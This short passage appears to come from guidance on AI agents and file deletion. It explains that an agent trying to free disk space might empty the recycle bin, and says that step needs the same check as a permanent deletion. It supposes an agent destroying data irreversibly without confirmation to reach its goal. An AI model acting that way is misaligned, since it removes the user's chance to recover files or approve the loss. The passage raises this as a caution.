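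The file also keeps taking up space during those 30 days. If the user asked for the deletion to free up disk space, the agent may find the disk still full and decide to empty the recycle bin. Emptying the bin destroys the data, so it needs the same check that the original deletion would have needed without a bin.
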